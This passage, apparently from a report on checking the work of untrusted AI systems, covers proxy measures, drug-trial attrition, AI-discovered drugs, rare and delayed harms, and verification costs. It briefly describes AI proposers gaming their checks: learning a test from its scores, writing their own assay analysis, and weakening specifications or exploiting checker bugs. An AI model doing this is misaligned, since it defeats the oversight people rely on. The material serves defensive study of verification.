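| Independent testers | Little by themselves | Little if they use the same simulator | Necessary, but not sufficient |
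| Observation in use | Yes, with a comparison group | Yes | Yes, unless the artifact waits or hides the harm |

Only measuring the final outcome fully solves the problem of a poor proxy, but the result applies only to the conditions tested. Even a trial that measures deaths can become a proxy if doctors use it to predict what will happen to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST result too far, from patients who had recently had a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions.

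Varied tests work best against searches that exploit a regularity in the test. In one of Lehman and colleagues' examples, researchers wanted simulated animals to learn which objects were edible, but food and poison always alternated, so the animals' neural networks ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. Keeping tests secret also helps, although a proposer that sees its scores gradually learns about the test, as described in the previous section.

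Independence matters most when the proposer or its owner benefits from a pass. A test is independent if the proposer has no influence over its selection, materials, measurement or analysis. If an AI system designs an enzyme and also writes the program that analyses the assay, the check still relies on the system's honesty. A second copy of the same system is a poor substitute for an outside tester because it may share the first copy's mistakes and aims.

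Commercial interests can have a similar influence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the history of the heart rhythm drugs is a case of massive sponsorship bias. But independent testers would not have been enough if they had counted only extra heartbeats.

Detecting Volkswagen's deception required both independence and different test conditions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the authorities uncovered the test-recognising software after independent analysis. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) describes how the agency then decided to stop relying on laboratory tests alone. Software can still recognise a road test, but the more closely a test resembles normal driving, the harder it is for software to run the emission controls only during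 the test.

Observing an artifact in use often requires a comparison group. The US regulator approved flecainide for a different rhythm disorder in 1985, so doctors had some experience with it before CAST. But a doctor who treated 20 patients like those in the trial would have expected about 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, a difference too small to notice. Observation also comes too late for irreversible harms, which "Rare and delayed harms" covers.

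The recycling company could have an outside laboratory test the enzyme on waste from several plants, without telling the proposer which plants or what acidity and temperature to expect. If the enzyme passes, the company could run it in one tank, keep a second tank without it for comparison, and continue measuring how much of the waste breaks down. An enzyme that works only on clean film, or only at the acidity of the original assay, would probably fail these tests before the company built a plant around it.

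## What drug development shows about checks in stages

The recycling company in the last section would test its enzyme first in a laboratory, then in one tank, and only then in a whole plant. Drug developers have tested drugs in stages like this for decades. Thousands of drug candidates have gone through the same sequence of tests, so researchers can count how often a candidate that passed one test failed the next, more realistic one.

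### The stages

Chemists first measure whether a molecule acts on its target, and biologists test in cells and animals whether it works and whether it is poisonous. Trials in people follow in three phases. The table combines the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) description of the phases, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, with the median trial lengths calculated in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018).

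| Stage | Main question | Tested on | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Does it act on the target, and is it poisonous? | Molecules, cells, animals | Several years |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people | 1.6 years |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred patients | 2.9 years |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.8 years |
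| Review | Does the evidence justify approval? | The company's data | Up to about two years |
| Surveillance | What did the trials miss? | Everyone who takes the drug | As long as it is on sale |

Each stage costs more per candidate than the one before, so it makes sense to run the cheap tests first, even though they are less realistic. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. Most of the cost of a successful drug comes from failed candidates.

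### How many candidates survive

Analysts usually count *programmes*, each of which is the development of one drug for one disease. The best-known success rates come from a series based on Biomedtracker, a commercial database. In the edition for 2011 to 2020, published with the American biotechnology trade association BIO, the pass rates for programmes entering each stage were 52.0% for Phase 1, 28.9% for Phase 2, 57.8% for Phase 3 and 90.6% for regulatory review.

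Of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase 1 at those rates, 520 reach Phase 2, 150 reach Phase 3, 87 reach the regulator and 79 (7.9%) end in approval. Testing in stages saves a great deal of money because companies run Phase 3 trials for only 150 programmes instead of 1,000.

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, updated the series for 2014 to 2023. Wong and colleagues used different databases and two different methods of counting. (Their databases and Biomedtracker all carry the Citeline brand, so the two studies are not completely independent.)

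| | Biomedtracker, 2011–2020 | Biomedtracker, 2014–2023 | Wong, phase by phase, 2005–2015 | Wong, path by path, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 47.3% | 35.2% | 66.4% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 28.0% | 27.4% | 48.6% |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 55.0% | 59.0%, including review | 59.0%, including review |
| Review | 90.6% | 91.8% | | |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 13.8% |

The 48.6% is an average over the study's nine disease groups, weighted by their number of programmes. Wong and colleagues originally printed a wrong overall figure for Phase 2, and in a *Corrigendum* (2018) they blamed the error on a formatting problem in Excel.

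The two methods differ mainly in how they treat missing trials. If the database shows a drug in Phase 1 and Phase 3 but not in Phase 2, the path-by-path method counts it as having passed Phase 2, while the phase-by-phase method leaves out such inferred passes. Wong and colleagues consider the path-by-path method more representative when records are missing. But it can exaggerate success, because it counts a missing Phase 1 trial as a pass if the drug later appears in Phase 2, and doesn't count the trial at all if the drug failed.

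Programmes that are still running are also why the three path-by-path rates multiply to 19%, not 13.8%. Wong and colleagues got 13.8% by dividing approvals by all programmes that had ended, which excludes about 8,800 that had passed at least one phase and were still in trials. This lowers the rate because the count includes all the early failures but leaves out many programmes that were doing well.

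The success rate also depends on what counts as a programme. Companies often try one drug against several diseases. If Wong and colleagues count only the leading disease for each drug, the path-by-path total rises from 13.8% to 21.6%. The total also varies by disease: it is 3.4% for cancer drugs and 25.5% for cardiovascular drugs. Anyone who claims that a new way of finding drugs doubles the success rate therefore has to compare similar drugs and count them by the same rules.

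What a stage tests can also change over time. According to Chancellor, the Phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, in part because companies once tested only a drug's safety in Phase 1 and now also look for early signs that it works. Success rates in Phases 2 and 3 fell as well, even though the added screening should have left better candidates for those phases. The later declines may have occurred because companies had moved on to harder diseases or had to beat better existing drugs.

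### Failures that the sequence caught, and failures that it missed

At the 2011–2020 rates, 63 of the 150 programmes that enter Phase 3 fail there, and another eight fail at review. All 71 had passed laboratory tests, animal tests and two rounds of trials in people, so passing the earlier stages is weak evidence that a drug is worth approving. The whole sequence may still be reliable, because a later stage stopped these drugs before they went on sale.

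Withdrawals after approval are a better guide to what the whole sequence of checks misses. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, companies withdrew three of them (1.4%) for safety reasons. After approval, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety withdrawal, new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or safety communication.

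Drugs approved after this sequence rarely had to come off the market, but in about a third of cases the trials missed something doctors needed to know. For this reason, many companies keep testing after approval. Wong and colleagues found an average of 3.2 trials in Phase 4, which studies drugs already on sale, compared with 2.8 in Phase 3.

The withdrawal rate is only a lower bound on the sequence's mistakes, because a drug that does nothing may stay on sale for years if it causes no obvious harm, and a drug that harms some patients may stay on sale for others. Flecainide, one of the heart drugs from the previous section, remained in use for other rhythm disorders after the trial showed that it was killing people who had had a heart attack. Some harms are also too rare for trials to detect (see "Rare and delayed harms").

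Nobody can count the good drugs that failed a test, because companies rarely retest a candidate after dropping it. A low success rate could therefore mean that most candidates are bad or that the tests reject many good ones.

### Why attrition overstates scientific failure

In these statistics, success in Phase 1 or 2 means that the company moved to the next phase. Companies also stop programmes for reasons unrelated to the drug's effects, such as a merger or a competitor reaching the market first. *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success*, a review of published success rates, reports that commercial reasons affected up to a third of the trials terminated in Phases 1 and 2 from 2005 to 2010. Chancellor also lists a lack of market potential among the leading causes.

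If a third of the programmes that stopped in Phase 2 did so for purely commercial reasons, then out of every 100 programmes in Phase 2, about 29 advanced, 24 stopped for commercial reasons and 47 stopped because of their results. Excluding the commercial stops raises the Phase 2 pass rate from 29% to 38%. The same correction raises the Phase 1 rate from 52% to 62%.

This is probably the largest correction the data allow, since a third is the upper figure. The two kinds of reason are also hard to separate, because a company may call a decision commercial when the drug worked slightly but not well enough to compete.

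### Why a better screen can beat a bigger one

From 1950 to 2010, the inflation-adjusted R&D cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though chemists learned to make and test molecules hundreds of times faster. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model to explain how this could happen.

In the model, each candidate has a score on a screen, such as a cell assay or a mouse experiment, and a second number for how well it would do in people. Both numbers follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the screen's *predictive validity*. At a correlation of 1, the screen ranks all candidates correctly, and at 0 its scores carry no information about how candidates would do in people. The company takes forward only candidates that score above a threshold, and it can set that threshold higher when it can screen more candidates.

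Suppose one candidate in 100 would succeed in people. The table shows the chance, calculated from the model, that a candidate the company takes forward would succeed.

| Predictive validity | Takes forward the top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

If a company's screen has a predictive validity of 0.4 and the company takes the top candidate in 1,000, it succeeds 14% of the time. Screening ten times as many candidates increases the success rate to 21%, while improving the validity to 0.5 instead increases it to 23%. Improving the validity to 0.6 increases the success rate more than screening a hundred times as many candidates.

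Scannell and Bosley found that, across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small or impossible to measure. Screening more candidates helps most when the screen is already good. At a correlation of 0.2, screening a hundred times as many adds only two percentage points.

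One good screen works better than a series of mediocre ones. In another of the paper's examples, one candidate in ten is good and each screen passes the top tenth. A single screen with a validity of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three screens in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the human outcome and with one another, need 70 candidates to find a good one, because each screen wrongly rejects some good candidates.

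A second screen can even make the choice of drug worse. Suppose two mouse experiments agree closely, but the second poorly predicts how people respond. A drug that does well in both probably has an effect particular to mice, so passing the second can lower the chance that it will work in patients. The same problem of shared errors made repeated enzyme assays less convincing than they seemed. Tests with different weaknesses, such as one for effectiveness and one for toxicity, add more information.

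The model's main weakness is that companies can rarely measure the correlation it depends on. Candidates that fail a screen are almost never tested in people, so nobody learns how well they would have worked. Real candidates may also not follow a bell curve, though Scannell and Bosley got mostly similar results with other distributions.

Scannell and Bosley's explanation for the rising costs is more speculative, but their calculation doesn't depend on it. They suggest that once a mouse or cell model predicts human outcomes well, companies use it to find good drugs, and research moves on to diseases with worse models. Chancellor similarly argues that the easy drugs came first, but Scannell and Bosley say more precisely what made them easy.

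An AI system that proposes more molecules moves a company to the right in the table. To move down, the company needs a screen that better predicts what happens in people. An AI system might provide one, for instance by forecasting trial results (see "Scoring predictions and building a track record"), but it would need to learn from good human data.

### Whether AI-designed drugs do better

AI has made the early work faster. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that developers can now get from a target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests in 13 to 18 months, instead of three to four years. Singh also reports that when researchers tested only 20 antibody designs from new AI models for each target, 16% to 20% worked in the laboratory, a hundredfold improvement on earlier methods. But the value of these designs depends on how well the laboratory test predicts results in patients.

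*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first systematic count of trial results for these drugs. Of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded (95% confidence interval 68% to 97%). Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, four succeeded (95% confidence interval 12% to 74%). The Phase 1 success rate is higher than the industry average, but the Phase 2 result is compatible with a rate much higher or much lower than average.

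If AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 at that rate and did as well as other drugs from then on, 13% of them would reach approval instead of 7.9%. But they may do worse than other drugs after Phase 1. AI systems may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which helps in Phase 1, without being any better at choosing which biological process to interfere with. In that case, drugs that would once have failed in Phase 1 would fail in Phase 2 instead, at greater expense. Bilodeau also warns that the Phase 1 advantage might not last.

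In 2026, the business news site PYMNTS reported a more favourable Phase 2 result, with 45% of programmes advancing at biotechnology companies built around AI, compared with 29% across the industry. It cautioned that the comparison rests on limited clinical data. If the 45% came from 20 programmes, a group of ordinary drugs with a true rate of 29% would do at least this well about 9% of the time. Researchers would need results from about 70 programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

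Even a large sample would leave two other explanations. The AI companies may work on easier diseases. In the path-by-path figures of Wong and colleagues, 33% of cancer programmes pass Phase 2, compared with 66% of cardiovascular ones. A small company with one promising drug may also go on to Phase 3 after a result that would lead a large company with 50 alternatives to stop. The small company would then have a higher Phase 2 rate but a lower Phase 3 rate.

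Other observers see no improvement yet. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI-derived drugs face the same obstacle in Phase 2 as other drugs. In one prominent failure, Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial. Singh quotes Brendan Frey, the founder of Deep Genomics, as saying that "we've just seen failure after failure". Singh also reports that in 2025 companies gave some AI-designed drugs lower priority and shelved others after Phase 2, and that others showed no sign of working in trials.

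About nine in ten ordinary drug candidates fail in clinical trials, so any group of new drugs will include many failures. A list of failures is therefore not evidence that AI-designed drugs are worse, and a few successes would not show that they are better.

### Zasocitinib and rentosertib

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA is reviewing the drug and expects to decide in early 2027.

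The results are very good, but it is not clear that AI deserves the credit. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a protein that was already a known target. Peter Tummino, the company's president of research and development, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

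The label "AI-discovered" matters because the samples are small. If four of ten AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase 2, counting one more successful drug as AI-discovered raises the rate from 40% to 45%. People who decide which drugs count after seeing the results will be tempted to leave out the failures. Companies could avoid this by stating before Phase 1 which parts of the work AI did.

Rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label. Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

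The result is encouraging, but each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease. Lung capacity is also only a surrogate for how patients feel and how long they live, which matter most to them. The difference of nearly 120 millilitres may well shrink in a larger trial, as first results often do.

Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Insilico took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate molecule, but this trial alone will take about three years.

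A good result would be strong evidence for rentosertib and would show that AI can find both a new target and a drug that works on it. It would be much weaker evidence about AI-designed drugs in general. Generate Biomedicines is also running Phase 3 trials of an AI-optimised antibody for severe asthma. If that antibody and rentosertib both pass Phase 3, as zasocitinib did, that would still be weak evidence that AI-designed drugs pass more often than ordinary ones, because three ordinary drugs would all pass about one time in five at the 2011–2020 rate.

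## Rare and delayed harms

A recycling company could run an AI-designed enzyme in one tank for a year without an accident. This would show that accidents aren't common, but not that they happen less than once in a hundred years, or that the workers will still be healthy twenty years from now.

### The rule of three

Suppose people run *n* independent trials, each with the same probability *p* of a failure. A trial can be a patient, a mile of driving or an hour of operation. The chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out every *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely, so the largest remaining *p* satisfies

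(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is very close to e^(−*np*), so *np* must equal −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After *n* trials without a failure, *p* is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With one failure, it becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence.

If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, the risk is probably no more than 1 in 1,000. But if a million people take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could have liver failure. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a group of 3,000.

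In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars. The US road death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. If there were one death, they would have to drive about 435 million miles. The table gives the distances for three questions and how long 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

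| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
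| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it really is 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

In a message to a system safety mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would require about a million miles of driving. Driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. This is a sensible way to get evidence sooner, but it makes crashes a proxy for deaths. If driverless cars crashed half as often as human drivers, but each crash was three times as likely to kill someone, they would cause 50% more deaths.

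For critical systems in airliners, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

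### The argument against testing alone

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy of a system that just meets this target would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

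Engineers normally fix each bug they find and continue testing, so they might hope to predict later failure rates from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about another 340,000 years.

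Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving the ones that rarely cause any. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Both papers conclude that testing can't demonstrate such low failure rates before a system goes into use. Systems this reliable may exist, but nobody can know that until they have run for a very long time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

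The lowest failure rate people can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing they can do. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject many readers' view that the 1993 paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

### When a clean record is worth less

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. Suppose 3,000 patients in 30 hospitals take a drug that becomes toxic only if a hospital stores it too warm. The 100 patients in each hospital then all get good medicine or all get bad medicine, so the trial amounts to 30 independent observations instead of 3,000. Even if no patient is harmed, the result is compatible with toxic medicine in almost one hospital in ten. Similarly, running 1,000 copies of an insulin pump's software on the same sequence of blood sugar readings is only one test.

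The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse it could be. Strictly speaking, engineers would have to start counting again after every update. The standard of comparison can change too. In 1994, the American road death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have needed about 173 million miles, instead of 275 million, to show that it matched human drivers.

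### Starting from prior evidence

The rule of three ignores what engineers usually know about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with test results. In a simple version of their model, engineers start by giving a system an even chance of running for *b* hours without a failure. If it then runs for *t* hours without a failure in testing, they should give it an even chance of running for another *b* + *t* hours. If they start out knowing nothing, *b* is zero, and a 1,000-hour test without a failure supports an even chance of another 1,000 hours. After the same test, they could give the system an even chance of running for another million hours only if they had given it an even chance of running for 999,000 hours beforehand.

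People often disagree about prior beliefs, and a complete set of them is hard to justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as a 90% chance that the software contains no dangerous fault. They then make worst-case assumptions about everything else.

Suppose the software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the engineers want to know how likely it is to run for another 10,000. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test, and one that causes extremely rare failures will probably do no harm in the next 10,000 hours. The worst case is a fault in between, which causes about one failure in 4,000 hours. Even then, the chance of 10,000 more hours without a failure is about 93%, compared with 9% for engineers who started out knowing nothing.

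However, 90 of those 93 percentage points come from the prior belief, so the method is only as reliable as the evidence for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good development practices and proofs are evidence that software has no faults, rather than that it has any particular failure rate. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which makes the 90% hard to justify.

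A good track record helps less than people may expect. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the 1993 paper gives the chance of success next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, an AI system whose first 20 pump designs all met the safety target would have about a 95% chance of meeting it with the next. This assumes that the next design is similar to the others and that the developer hasn't replaced the AI model.

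### Stress tests

If harsher conditions make failures 100 times as frequent, an hour of testing under those conditions provides as much evidence as 100 hours of normal use. For example, engineers can test an insulin pump's rubber seal at high temperature to find out how it will age. But they have to know how much the heat speeds up ageing, and the seal has to fail in the same way as it would at body temperature. If the seal melts in the oven but would slowly crack in normal use, the test reveals little about the cracking.

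Littlewood and Strigini think this approach rarely works for software, which fails because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. Engineers can still run software faster than in normal use, but Butler and Finelli show this helps mainly with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at their target rate falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software already receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it at a tenth of a second per input saves no time.

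Cheaper computers now make very long simulated tests possible. But as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, confidence in the result then depends more on whether the simulation is right and whether the program that checks the answers can detect wrong ones.

### Redundancy

Butler and Finelli describe a system in which three versions of a program vote on each answer, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. Engineers could then measure each version's failure rate in a feasible time and use those rates to calculate the system's.

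This depends entirely on the versions failing independently. If we know only how often each version fails, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

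Programmers who work separately may still struggle with the same inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each programmer's version of a program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Any two versions both fail on about one input in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* reports clear evidence that redundancy still makes software more reliable than a single version. But engineers can't rule out rare joint failures by testing, because that would take as much testing as the whole system would. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence would predict. A 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance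 of revealing even one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also mention that designers can avoid the problem by arranging the rest of the system so that no software has to be this reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry said that nobody should assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 uses for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### Harms that appear years later

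Testing more patients or more copies helps reveal rare harms, but not harms that appear only after the test ends. Let *G* be the share of all eventual harms that appear by the end of a test. If no harm is seen in *n* people, the test limits the eventual rate of harm to about 3/(*nG*). If 1% of the harms appear within the first year, a one-year trial of a million patients is only as informative about eventual harm as following 10,000 patients for life. If none appear in the first year, *G* is zero and the trial sets no limit, whatever its size.

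Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, mainly to prevent miscarriages. A placebo-controlled trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago, published in 1953, found that it didn't prevent them. Many doctors kept prescribing it, partly because it seemed harmless.

In 1971, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. For each patient, the researchers found four other women born at about the same time in the same hospital. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, but none of the 32 other women's mothers had. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that all seven mothers who took it would be patients' mothers would be 1 in 5⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Later that year, the US Food and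 Drug Administration warned doctors not to prescribe DES to pregnant women.

Later research put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for daughters exposed before birth. About 800 women in the Chicago trial took DES, so they would have had about 400 daughters. There was only about a one-in-three chance that any of these daughters would develop the cancer, so the investigators would probably have found no cases even if they had followed every daughter into adulthood. A trial 100 times as large would probably have produced about 40 cases, but the investigators would still have had to wait until the daughters were in their teens or twenties, and to think of examining them in a trial that was about pregnancies.

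Tests on short-lived animals can reveal delayed harms sooner. Researchers later found similar tumours in mice exposed to DES around the time of birth, and a mouse grows old in about two years. A test on two generations of mice might therefore have given a warning decades earlier. But finding no tumours in mice would not have ruled out the cancer in people, for the reasons given in the section on drug development.

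### What monitoring after release can recover

Once a product is in use, evidence accumulates much faster than in a trial. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. They had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes under those conditions. But the company did the analysis itself, and analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

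The data don't settle the question about deaths. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, with a 9% chance of none at all, so even a record without a death would have fallen just short of the 95% standard. Waymo (2026) says that its cars now drive over 4 million miles a week, so they would have passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026. Monitoring after release can therefore answer a question that Kalra and Paddock thought test-driving before release could not, but passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

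Monitoring works best when the harm is easy to recognise. Herbst and his colleagues needed only eight patients because the cancer was so unusual in young women. Suppose DES had instead raised the rate of a common disease from 1% to 1.1%. This would have caused as many extra cases per 1,000 daughters as the cancer did, but researchers would have needed about 160,000 exposed daughters and as many unexposed ones to detect the increase reliably.

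If a harm is irreversible, monitoring can prevent it only in people who haven't been exposed yet. If 100,000 women a year take a drug like DES and the first cancers appear after 20 years, two million women will have taken it by then. They will have about a million daughters, of whom about 1,000 will get the cancer even if doctors stop prescribing the drug that day. Monitoring can still help these daughters, because doctors who know about the risk can examine them regularly and treat the cancer early.

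Harms that affect all users at once are even harder to rule out by testing. If 100,000 insulin pumps run for a year without failing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 independent failures per 100,000 pumps per year. But the same software might stop every pump on a certain date, or after a certain change in the mobile network. For a shared failure like this, the year counts as one observation instead of 100,000, so the upper bound is about three such failures a year, which is too high to be reassuring. When one happens, it may affect every user at once, leaving no one to protect.

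A staged release can reduce both dangers. The manufacturer could install new software in 1,000 pumps first, so that a shared failure would affect only 1,000 people. This works as long as each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. That is easy to arrange for a pump that fails within weeks, but the first stage for a drug like DES would have to last 20 years. A staged release also requires the product to stay where people put it. If a company releases into the sea a microbe that makes the plastic-eating enzyme, the microbe may spread before anyone has finished studying the first stage, and no one can recall it.

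## The cost, delay and danger of running the test

Many plans for using untrusted AI systems assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Wei calls this "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Cook (2024) concludes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable if people can check it far more easily than they could have produced it.

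### When checking costs more than producing

The argument works well for proof certificates. A search for a proof may run into millions of dead ends, but the finished proof contains only the steps that worked, and the checker goes through each of them once. If a proof is too long to check, people can ask the AI system for a shorter one.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. The design has to work even if an agent weakens a specification until it is trivial or exploits a bug in a checker. People still have to review the specifications.

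An AI system that designs an enzyme can't supply experimental evidence that the enzyme works, because someone has to make it and test it first. Writing the sequence may cost a few cents, but making the protein and measuring its effect takes weeks. Testing whether a drug slows dementia takes hundreds of patients and several years, however much computation went into choosing the drug.

The proposer can still save time and money by suggesting a good experiment. If two explanations of how a bacterium resists an antibiotic predict different results in a one-week test, biologists may not need the six-month test they had planned. They have to judge for themselves whether the quick test distinguishes the explanations, since the proposer may be wrong about that too.

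### Evidence that testing is falling behind

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* claims that the gap between generating ideas and validating them is widening in most disciplines. The article draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers but gives no figures for how many hypotheses are waiting to be tested or for how long. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright similarly argues that experiments and clinical trials can't easily grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas, but offers no data.

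The figures in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) concern papers rather than laboratory tests. Ma cites a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference, and benchmarks in which automated systems missed many of the serious errors in manuscripts. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much work that it kept many bad papers out. AI has removed most of that work without making papers much easier to check.

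Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Readers could then check one link at a time instead of reconstructing the argument from the text. This would make papers easier to review, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of repeating the experiments.

The speed and low cost of generation are better documented. Kong and colleagues report that one AI system wrote papers for about $15 each and that another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. *From prediction to realization* reports that AI has identified millions of material structures that should be stable, but that researchers had made only several hundred of them when the results were published. This comparison is the closest to a direct measure of the gap between generation and testing, but it exaggerates the shortage of laboratories because nobody needs most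 of those materials.

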